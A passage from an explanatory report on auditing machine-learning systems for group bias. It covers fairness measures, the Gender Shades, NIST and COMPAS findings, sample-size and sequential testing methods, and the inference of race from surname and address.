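# Auditing machine-learning systems for bias and error: how it is done and how far it can work

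## What does an audit for bias and error measure?

Banks, employers, courts, police forces and welfare offices use machine-learning systems to sort people. An audit tests such a system's behaviour against a stated standard. An audit for bias and error checks whether the system's decisions are wrong more often, or less favourable, for some groups of people than for others. Auditors usually compare the groups that discrimination law protects, such as women and men, ethnic groups or age bands.

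Most of these systems contain a learned model, a program whose behaviour an algorithm has fitted to past data. In a rule-based system, people write the conditions themselves, such as "income under X, so eligible". Researchers in the United States argued through the late 1960s and the 1970s over what makes a test for a job or a college place fair. Some of the measures below were used in educational and psychological testing before anyone applied them to learned models.

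### From a score to a decision

Auditors mostly deal with classifiers, models that sort cases into classes, usually two. The classifier computes a score for each case, say between 0 and 1. A high score means the case looks likely to belong to the "positive" class, which in a fraud check is the class of fraudulent claims. Somebody then picks a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the actual positives but also flags more harmless cases. A higher threshold flags fewer of both.

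In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) says that the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. An audit result therefore holds for a model at a particular threshold, and a model that passes at one threshold can fail at another.

The auditor also needs a label for each case to judge whether the decision was right. The label is the recorded outcome, such as whether the claim was fraudulent or whether the police arrested the defendant again. Labels contain errors, but the definitions below treat them as correct.

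### Who audits, and with what access

A system's first auditor is often its maker. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, cites a 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh of 19 American methods for predicting reoffending. In most cases they found only one or two US studies of a tool's validity, frequently by the people who had developed it. A maker or user can also hire an auditor. The UK Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test the face-search software that British police use, and New York City requires employers to obtain audits of certain hiring software.

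Outsiders such as journalists and academics work with whatever data they can get. Regulators have legal powers but may also depend on tests that others have run. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of bias in the police software only when the Laboratory's results were about to come out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

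Auditors also differ in what they can see. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Each query consists of one input sent to the model and the answer it returns. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, or its internal activity as it handles a case. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) observe that auditors of web platforms hardly ever see the algorithm or the training data, and argue that regulators should get more than black-box access. NIST's face-recognition tests are also black-box, although NIST runs them on its own large collections of private images. ProPublica had even less access when it examined COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. It could not query the software and had only the scores of past defendants, which it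 obtained from a Florida sheriff's office through a public records request.

### The basic measures

All the common measures come from counting four kinds of case. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to pick claims for investigation and pays the rest at once. A claim is faulty if it asks for more than the claimant is due. The auditor takes 1,000 claims from each of two groups and determines whether each claim is faulty. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

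| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Faulty and not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Correct but flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Correct and not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The **selection rate** is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here payment without an investigation. It is 500 in 1,000, or 50%, for group A and 800 in 1,000, or 80%, for group B. A group's **impact ratio** is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group A, this is 50/80, or 0.625. Under the **four-fifths rule**, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8, such as group A's, suggests adverse impact. The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between the two groups' selection rates, here 30 percentage points.

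None of these figures requires a label, which Godinot and colleagues give as one reason for using demographic parity in their own work. This is a large practical advantage when nobody knows the true outcomes. But the figures don't take into account that 500 claims in group A and 200 in group B were in fact faulty.

Error rates compare the model's decisions with the labels. The **false positive rate** is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags. The model flags 100 of the 500 correct claims in group A (20%) and 40 of the 800 in group B (5%), so a claimant with a correct claim is four times as likely to face an investigation in group A as in group B. The **false negative rate** is the share of actual positives that the model misses, which is 20% in both groups.

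An audit can also measure the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, called the **positive predictive value**, or PPV. Here it is 80% in both groups (400/500 in group A and 160/200 in group B), so the model satisfies predictive parity. **Calibration** requires that people with equal scores have equal chances of being positives, whatever their group. If this model issues only two scores, "high" and "low", it meets this condition for the high score but not for the low one, since 20% of the unflagged claims in group A are faulty, compared with 5% in group B.

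So the same 2,000 decisions have equal false negative rates, equal predictive values and a fourfold gap in false positives, and they fail the four-fifths rule. An auditor who reported only one of these results could truthfully make the model look fair or unfair.

### What an overall accuracy figure hides

Makers have usually advertised a single accuracy figure. The best-known demonstration of this figure's weakness is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified photographs of faces as "male" or "female".

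Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two existing collections of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They therefore assembled their own, with official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they picked for the high share of women in parliament and for contrasting skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and ran the portraits through the three services in April and May 2017. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

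| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An overall error rate is an average that weights each subgroup (a set of people who share one or more attributes) by its share of the test set. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits and at least 61% of each service's errors. They were scarcer in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, where 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's error rates for the four subgroups stayed the same but the test set had the make-up of IJB-A, its overall error rate would drop from 6.3% to about 2.2%.

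Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker faces, but 20.8% for darker women. Because the European portraits tended to be sharper, Buolamwini and Gebru also checked the South African portraits separately. These were consistent in lighting and pose and included both lighter and darker people. All of Microsoft's errors on them were on darker women, 23.8% of whom it got wrong. The audit could not show how the errors would shift at other thresholds, because the vendors offered no way to change them. It also did not measure how well the services recognise who a person is, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex from a portrait.

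### What official tests of face recognition find now

Face recognition is the task that police and border agencies care about, and it has become much more accurate. The software compares two photographs, computes a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a set threshold. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a Federation of American Scientists report with data up to March 2026, summarises NIST's results. Between 2020 and 2025 the error rate for comparing two good photographs fell by two-thirds. The best system of January 2025 missed about one true match in 800, at a threshold where it wrongly matched about one pair of strangers in 33,000.

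In NIST's tests, the rate of missed matches now varies little between groups, but the rate of false matches still varies a great deal. For the top system of March 2025, the false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Averaged over the ten best systems, the rate was about 4.6 times higher for women than for men and 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans (the column description on NIST's page lists East Africa instead of West Africa). Grother's June 2026 slides still show large differences when a single threshold is used worldwide. When one algorithm compared different men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, it produced a false match about once in 24,000 comparisons for Poland and about once in 1,600 for some countries in other regions.

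According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the two kinds of error have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on photography. They can occur when dark skin is poorly lit or when nobody has adjusted the camera for a very tall person. False matches occur even with excellent pictures, when an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs from one group. This can happen if its training data contained too few people from that group.

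These ratios don't show how high the error rates are. FAS points out that if two groups' error rates fall from 2% and 4% to 1% and 2%, the difference between them halves but the ratio stays at two. Whether the ratio still matters depends on how common errors are in practice, and grainy surveillance images produce far more of them than passport photographs do. Estimates for very narrow groups are also noisy, and dividing one by another gives an even noisier ratio. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told FAS that in real use the company sees racial differences of a factor of about 1.5, well below NIST's numbers.

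British tests show that error rates depend heavily on the threshold. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) examined the algorithm police use to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The tests used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were absent from the database wrongly produced a candidate in 0.04% of cases for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. As in *Gender Shades*, dividing the groups further revealed another gap, with a rate of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the inequality moved to missed matches. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects who were in the database, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black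 subjects.

Police forces successfully argued against a measure that reduced the bias, after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stresses that trained staff check every candidate and that no decision is based on the match alone. The department has since bought a different algorithm and reports settings at which it searches accurately with no significant variation between groups.

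The newest of these British tests, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), evaluated software that scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Under the Laboratory's criteria, the system was equitable at thresholds of 55 and 63 but inequitable at 50 with the larger of two watchlists. Those criteria allow a statistically significant difference between groups if the consequences for the people affected are negligible. The favourable result at 55 is also based on only three volunteers who set off false alerts, even with an oversized watchlist of 180,000 faces. That is too few to reveal a difference between groups if there is one.

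### The dispute over COMPAS

In face recognition, people agree on what counts as a mistake, and it is fairly clear who is harmed. But the argument over COMPAS, which began in 2016, was about which mistakes to count. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Judges in many parts of the United States see that score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial or, in some places, what sentence to give.

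ProPublica collected the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records, and looked at who faced charges for a new offence within two years. It treated scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. For the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants with a full two years of records, it found:

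| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, score 5 or above | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, score 4 or below | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, score 5 or above | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, score 4 or below | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was right about equally often for both groups, 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other researchers showed that the scores were also well calibrated. ProPublica answered that the tool looks "very different" to defendants, especially those it wrongly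 marks as future criminals, than to the judges who are its customers.

A later check of the data did not settle the dispute, in which both sides had calculated real properties of the same tool. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had assembled its two-year dataset incorrectly. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%, and also distorted the predictive values. It barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its case.

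### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' demands were incompatible. The argument uses four quantities, each of which the auditor computes separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate: the share of the group that is truly positive, here the share that reoffends
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who are truly positive
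- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of true positives that the tool misses
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of true negatives that the tool wrongly flags

Take a group of *N* people. It contains *pN* true positives, and the tool catches (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. Since a share PPV of all flags is right, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* true negatives in the group gives the false positive rate:

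FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity holds for any classifier because it follows from the definitions alone. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too.

In the welfare example, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, so the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8. Group A has a base rate of 50%, so its first factor is 1 and its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. Group B has a base rate of 20%, so its first factor is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and its false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%.

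The office could equalize the false positive rates in either of two ways, but each would create another gap between the groups. It could raise group B's rate to 20% by flagging 160 correct claims there instead of 40, but then only half of the flags in group B would be right, compared with 80% in group A. It could instead lower group A's rate to 5% and keep 80% of its flags right, but the model would then have to miss 80% of the faulty claims in that group.

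In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If predictive values and false negative rates had been equal, this difference would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The observed ratio was 1.9. It was higher mainly because the tool flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white ones. Chouldechova's result therefore accounts for some of the imbalance but doesn't show that it had to be this large. This breakdown is rough because the mistake in the data makes the base rates too high.

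Critics objected that ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova also found substantial gaps in the error rates at a higher cut-off.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They showed that, outside two special cases, no method can meet three conditions at once. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positives. The average score of the actual positives must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of the actual negatives.

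A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people whose actual outcome is positive and *y* the average score of those whose outcome is negative. The conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. Both groups can satisfy this equation only if their base rates are equal or if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that the scores predict every outcome perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human judges.

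### Choosing a measure

Neither theorem shows which condition to drop, so the choice has to depend on what the decision does to people. Chouldechova gives a simple case in which a high-risk score brings a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the added penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an added penalty of twelve months, Black defendants who never reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who never did. A judge who sees only the scores would find nothing wrong, because a high score means much the same for everyone.

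Where a high score brings help, such as a place on a support programme, the false negative rate deserves more attention because being flagged is an advantage. In hiring, the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so the auditor often has only selection rates to work with. In a police face search, the risk from a false match falls on people whose custody photographs are in the database, which is a reason to look at false matches first. The National Physical Laboratory notes that a false match does no direct harm to the unknown person in the submitted image.

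An auditor therefore has to choose and defend the measure, the threshold and the groups to compare. "The model is unbiased" is too vague to test, but someone else can check the claim that, among people who did not reoffend, the share with a score of 5 or above differs by less than five percentage points between Black and white defendants. COMPAS would have failed that test by a wide margin in Broward County.

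## How much data does it take to detect a gap between groups?

An auditor usually sees only a sample of a model's decisions. Two groups' selection rates will usually differ at least slightly in a sample, even if the model selects from both at the same rate in the long run. Suppose a screening model selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interview. The impact ratio is 0.8, right at the limit of the four-fifths rule, but the gap could reflect which 200 people happened to apply that month.

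### The standard error and the z-test

The standard error (SE) measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value. For the difference between two selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, it is

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

In the example, the standard error is 0.07, or 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap of 10 points, from about −4 to +24. These figures could have come from a model that slightly favours women or one that heavily favours men.

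The z-test starts from the assumption that there is no true difference. Both groups then share one selection rate, which the auditor estimates by pooling them: 90 of 200, or 45%. Dividing the gap by the standard error under this assumption gives

z = 0.10 / √( 0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100) ) ≈ 1.4

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance in 5% of samples. A z of at least 1.4 in either direction happens by chance in about 16%, too often to rule chance out. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows US guidance and counts a gap as adverse impact only if it breaks the four-fifths rule and has a z of at least 1.96. The gap among the 200 applicants meets neither condition. With the same selection rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, z would be 4.5.

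A gap that fails the test may still be real. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual test suits an outside auditor who wants to prove a model unfair. A company that wants to prove its model fair should instead have to rule out any gap above a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, the example would fail that test too, because its interval reaches 24 points.

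### Planning the size of an audit

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. Auditors often aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the formula that Singh and colleagues give reduces to

*n* per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / gap²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For selection rates of 50% and 40%, the auditor needs 385 people per group. With only 100 per group, the auditor would detect this gap about 30% of the time.

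Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 people per group. A fixed impact ratio is much harder to test when few people are selected. If a model selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the ratio is still 0.8, but the gap is only two points and the auditor needs about 3,200 people per group. Very large gaps need little data. About 40 portraits per group would usually have revealed the gap between Microsoft's error rates for darker- and lighter-skinned women in *Gender Shades*.

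An auditor who works with whoever applies cannot choose the group sizes. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40% with 80% power takes about 9,600 applicants, about 192 of them from the group. That is fewer than the 385 needed from each group when the groups are the same size, because the comparison group is so large that its selection rate adds almost no uncertainty. Collecting 385 members of the smaller group would take about 19,000 applicants and raise the power to about 98%.

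An auditor who can choose whom to test should sample the smaller group more heavily. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts from US census survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000. It predicted a high income 9 percentage points less often for Black people than for white people. With the most efficient split, which is close to half and half, an auditor needs 855 people to detect that gap. By the same calculation, an auditor who drew people at random from this dataset, where about 7% are Black, would need more than 3,000.

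Detecting gaps in error rates usually takes larger samples, because each rate is based on only some of the people. The same model correctly identified 79% of the white high earners and 68% of the Black ones. This gap is wider than the one in selection rates, but detecting it takes 1,379 people, because those with low incomes aren't counted in it. Detecting a gap of 0.3 percentage points in the share of low-income predictions that were correct would take nearly 850,000 people.

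The formulas also assume that the cases are independent, which is not always true. In data on diabetes patients, *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates by race using 43 hospital stays from 38 patients in one group and 31 stays from 24 patients in the other, so the comparison contains even less information than the number of stays suggests. The same study reran models under different numerical settings and checked whether gaps stayed on the same side of a limit of 0.05. Six of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained the limit changed, while none of the 43 with an interval entirely on one side did.

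### Intersections of attributes

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes. Among 10,000 applicants, a group with a 2% share has 200 members. About 100 are women, and if they are split evenly across four age bands, each band has about 25.

If a group is too small, no result can show a statistically significant disadvantage. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum size in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for the result to be significant. This is because, when everyone has a 90% chance of rejection, the model will reject all of a group of ten by chance about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). For a group of 35, the figure falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for a deviation in one direction. The 25 women in one age band would therefore be too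 few, even if the model rejected all of them. The minimum is smaller when rejection is less common. If the model rejects half of all applicants, 9 rejections in a group of 10 are enough.

Many audits ignore group size and flag any gap above a fixed limit. Ferrara and colleagues compared a limit of 10 percentage points with their own test, using models trained on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. Their test uses confidence intervals for large groups. For small groups, it simulates many selection rates that fit the observed counts and checks whether a gap of zero is plausible. For one small subgroup, the fixed limit flagged discrimination in roughly half of the splits, depending on who ended up in the test set, while their test consistently found too little evidence. In a census dataset, the fixed limit missed a gap of less than 10 points in a group large enough to make it statistically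 significant.

Statistical tests protect auditors from such false alarms, but they often miss real gaps in small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a 15-point gap in subgroups of different sizes. Its method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends that auditors report a subgroup without a significant gap as unresolved, together with its size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Auditors who suspect harm in a group too small to test should look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions. Collecting more data or merging similar groups also helps, although merging can hide the difference the auditor is looking for. An auditor who tests dozens of subgroups will also find some significant gaps by chance.

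### Testing while the data arrive

The auditor of a live system receives new decisions every day and would like to report a gap as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The ordinary z-test cannot be used this way, because its 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test at a sample size fixed in advance. Even if a model is fair, the measured gap fluctuates by chance as decisions come in, so an auditor who tests every week and stops at the first significant result will eventually mistake a fluctuation for a real gap.

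Medical researchers have long known the problem from clinical trials. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers repeatedly compare two equally good treatments at the 5% level:

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited testing the chance reaches 100%, as *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also notes.

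Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with a game. An imaginary gambler who doubts that the model is fair starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on its decisions:

1. The gambler chooses a stake between −1 and 1 before seeing the next decisions. A positive stake is a bet that the model favours men.
2. The auditor observes the model's decisions on one man and one woman, and records 1 for a selection and 0 for a rejection.
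3. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result). With a stake of 0.2, it grows by 20% if the model selects only the man, shrinks by 20% if it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the auditor declares the model unfair and stops.

If the model is fair, gains and losses are equally likely, and no betting strategy can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 would have an expected wealth above 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole game, so the auditor can check after every decision and still keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. To keep it at or below α, the auditor sets the threshold at 1/α.

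If the model selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the gambler gains on 30% of pairs and loses on 20%. The best stake is then 0.2, and the gambler's wealth grows by about 1% per pair on average, reaching 20 after roughly 300 pairs. In practice the gambler doesn't know the best stake. The method of Chugg and colleagues starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair, which takes longer. The expected number of pairs again grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so small gaps still take many pairs to detect.

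Chugg and colleagues compared betting with conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating a conventional test without correction occasionally found the unfairness sooner, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. Making the test stricter each time mostly fixed the false alarms but slowed detection, and betting was almost always the fastest method at any given rate of false alarms. Its guarantee also held when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. The auditor can also set a tolerance and raise the alarm only for gaps above, say, five points.

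Stopping early can also leave an audit without an answer. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested income-prediction models with a tolerance of five points between women and men. After each query, their procedure compares how well the data fit a gap within the tolerance and a gap beyond it. It stops when one explanation is sufficiently ahead, or after at most 4,000 queries. The results for one type of model, over 20 runs with access only to its decisions, were these:

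| Dataset and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| California, true positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The procedure saved much work when the gap was far above the tolerance, but was often inconclusive when the gap was close to it. In the close case, testing the whole available sample at once gave the right answer every time. However, the researchers had defined the right answer by the gap in that same sample, which makes the comparison less impressive. They also do not guarantee exact error rates, and their procedure wrongly rejected a different, compliant model in 10% of runs.

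Auditing selection rates took fewer queries when the auditor could see the model's raw numerical output instead of a yes or no. For the California data, the average fell from 2,349 queries to 708. Seeing the raw output didn't consistently reduce the number of queries needed for true positive rates. An audit that uses raw outputs also compares their averages, which can differ between groups even if the decisions don't.

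An auditor who chooses queries carefully needs fewer of them. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, fit two stand-in models to the answers received so far, one with the largest gap consistent with those answers and one with the smallest. They then query the cases where the two models' predictions differ most. On a hate-speech detector with a planted bias, this method took 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02 on their scale, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. At a looser margin of 0.05, the figures were 80 and 452. The auditor still needs to know the correct label and the group for each case.

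### When nobody has recorded the group

Companies often lack this information. Lenders in the United States must not discriminate by race, but they generally may not collect an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages. For mortgages, the law requires them to collect it. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that for other loans, lenders may ask applicants to volunteer their race if the answer is used only to check compliance.

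When giving demographic information is optional, many people don't give it or are never asked for it. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from the hiring-software company pymetrics, race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect it. The researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race, and their results for Black applicants cover only 772 of 1,746 positions. They expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result.

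American auditors often infer race from surname and address instead. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of this product over all races)

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that the person's neighbourhood contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each race gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.6/2.2, or 73%. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), combining surname and address has been more accurate in many datasets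 than using either alone. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false because relatives live near each other. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) therefore adds voter-list data on where surnames occur.

BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine against a major American car-loan company. Critics attacked the fine because the method appeared to overstate racial gaps. Courts have also received BISG estimates in voting-rights cases, and Meta agreed to use a related method to reduce racial bias in ad delivery.

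### How errors in inferred race change the gap

Chen and colleagues explain the overstatement with an invented town that has a rich and a poor neighbourhood, each with 100 loan applicants. Group A makes up 70% of applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30% in the poor one, and everyone else belongs to group B. An auditor who knows only the addresses assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B. If the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points, but the auditor measures rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

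The auditor can avoid assigning each applicant to a single group by counting everyone in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B, and the reverse in the poor one. The table compares the two methods. In its second row, the lender approves B applicants 10 percentage points more often than A applicants from the same neighbourhood (80% against 70% in the rich one, 30% against 20% in the poor one). In the third row, the lender favours A applicants instead.

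| Lender's policy | True gap (points) | Hard assignment | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B among neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A among neighbours | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Fractional counting gives the right answer in the first row because race makes no difference once the address is known. It understates the gap in the third row, where the lender discriminates directly. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) states that the standard estimate is biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. A lender who treats neighbours differently because of their race violates this condition. In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that fractional counting tended to understate the gap, while hard assignment usually overstated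 it by an amount that depended heavily on the probability required for an assignment.

Hard assignment can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 70% of the majority and 50% of a minority, and errors in inferred race are unrelated to approval. If 30% of the people assigned to the minority belong to the majority, the minority's approval rate appears to be 56%. If 5% of those assigned to the majority belong to the minority, the majority's rate appears to be 69%. The 20-point gap then appears to be 13 points. Xin and colleagues show that such mixing pulls estimates for smaller groups towards the majority's, even if the overall accuracy of the inference is high. They then compared inferred with self-reported race for voters in North Carolina, using car insurance premiums for each postal area. Inferred race made some gaps look too small and others too large, partly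 because the errors varied with an area's income and racial make-up.

More data of the same kind won't remove these errors. Xin and colleagues cite a proof by Kallus and others that inferred race generally gives only a range for the gap, not its exact size, and the range can be very wide. In the second row of the table, the numbers of applicants and approvals in each neighbourhood are consistent with any gap from 94 points in favour of A to 14 points in favour of B.

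### Objections to collecting the data

The privacy objection is that an audit creates sensitive records about people who may never have agreed to it, and labels some of them wrongly. The records could leak, or the company could use them in its decisions. Hartmann and colleagues note that audits with many queries can also conflict with the data minimisation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits organisations to the personal data they need. One reason for the ban on asking borrowers about race is that a lender cannot deliberately act on information it doesn't have.

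A model can produce racial gaps even when it isn't given race. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in models that judged applicants only by how they played online games. A ban on collecting race can therefore leave a gap in place while making it harder to measure. Collection can instead be allowed and use prohibited, as in American mortgage lending. Companies can also limit what auditors learn about individuals. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) proposes a way to do this for LinkedIn members, but the method relies on BISG and inherits BISG's biases. Its six racial categories may also be too broad to show differences within them.

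Auditors don't need to know everyone's group, either. By the earlier calculation, answers from 385 people in each group would usually reveal a ten-point gap. After making its decisions, a company could let an outside auditor survey a random sample of applicants and withhold the answers from the company's staff. The result would still be biased if the people who refuse to answer fare differently from those who answer.

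## Can an auditor check every subgroup?

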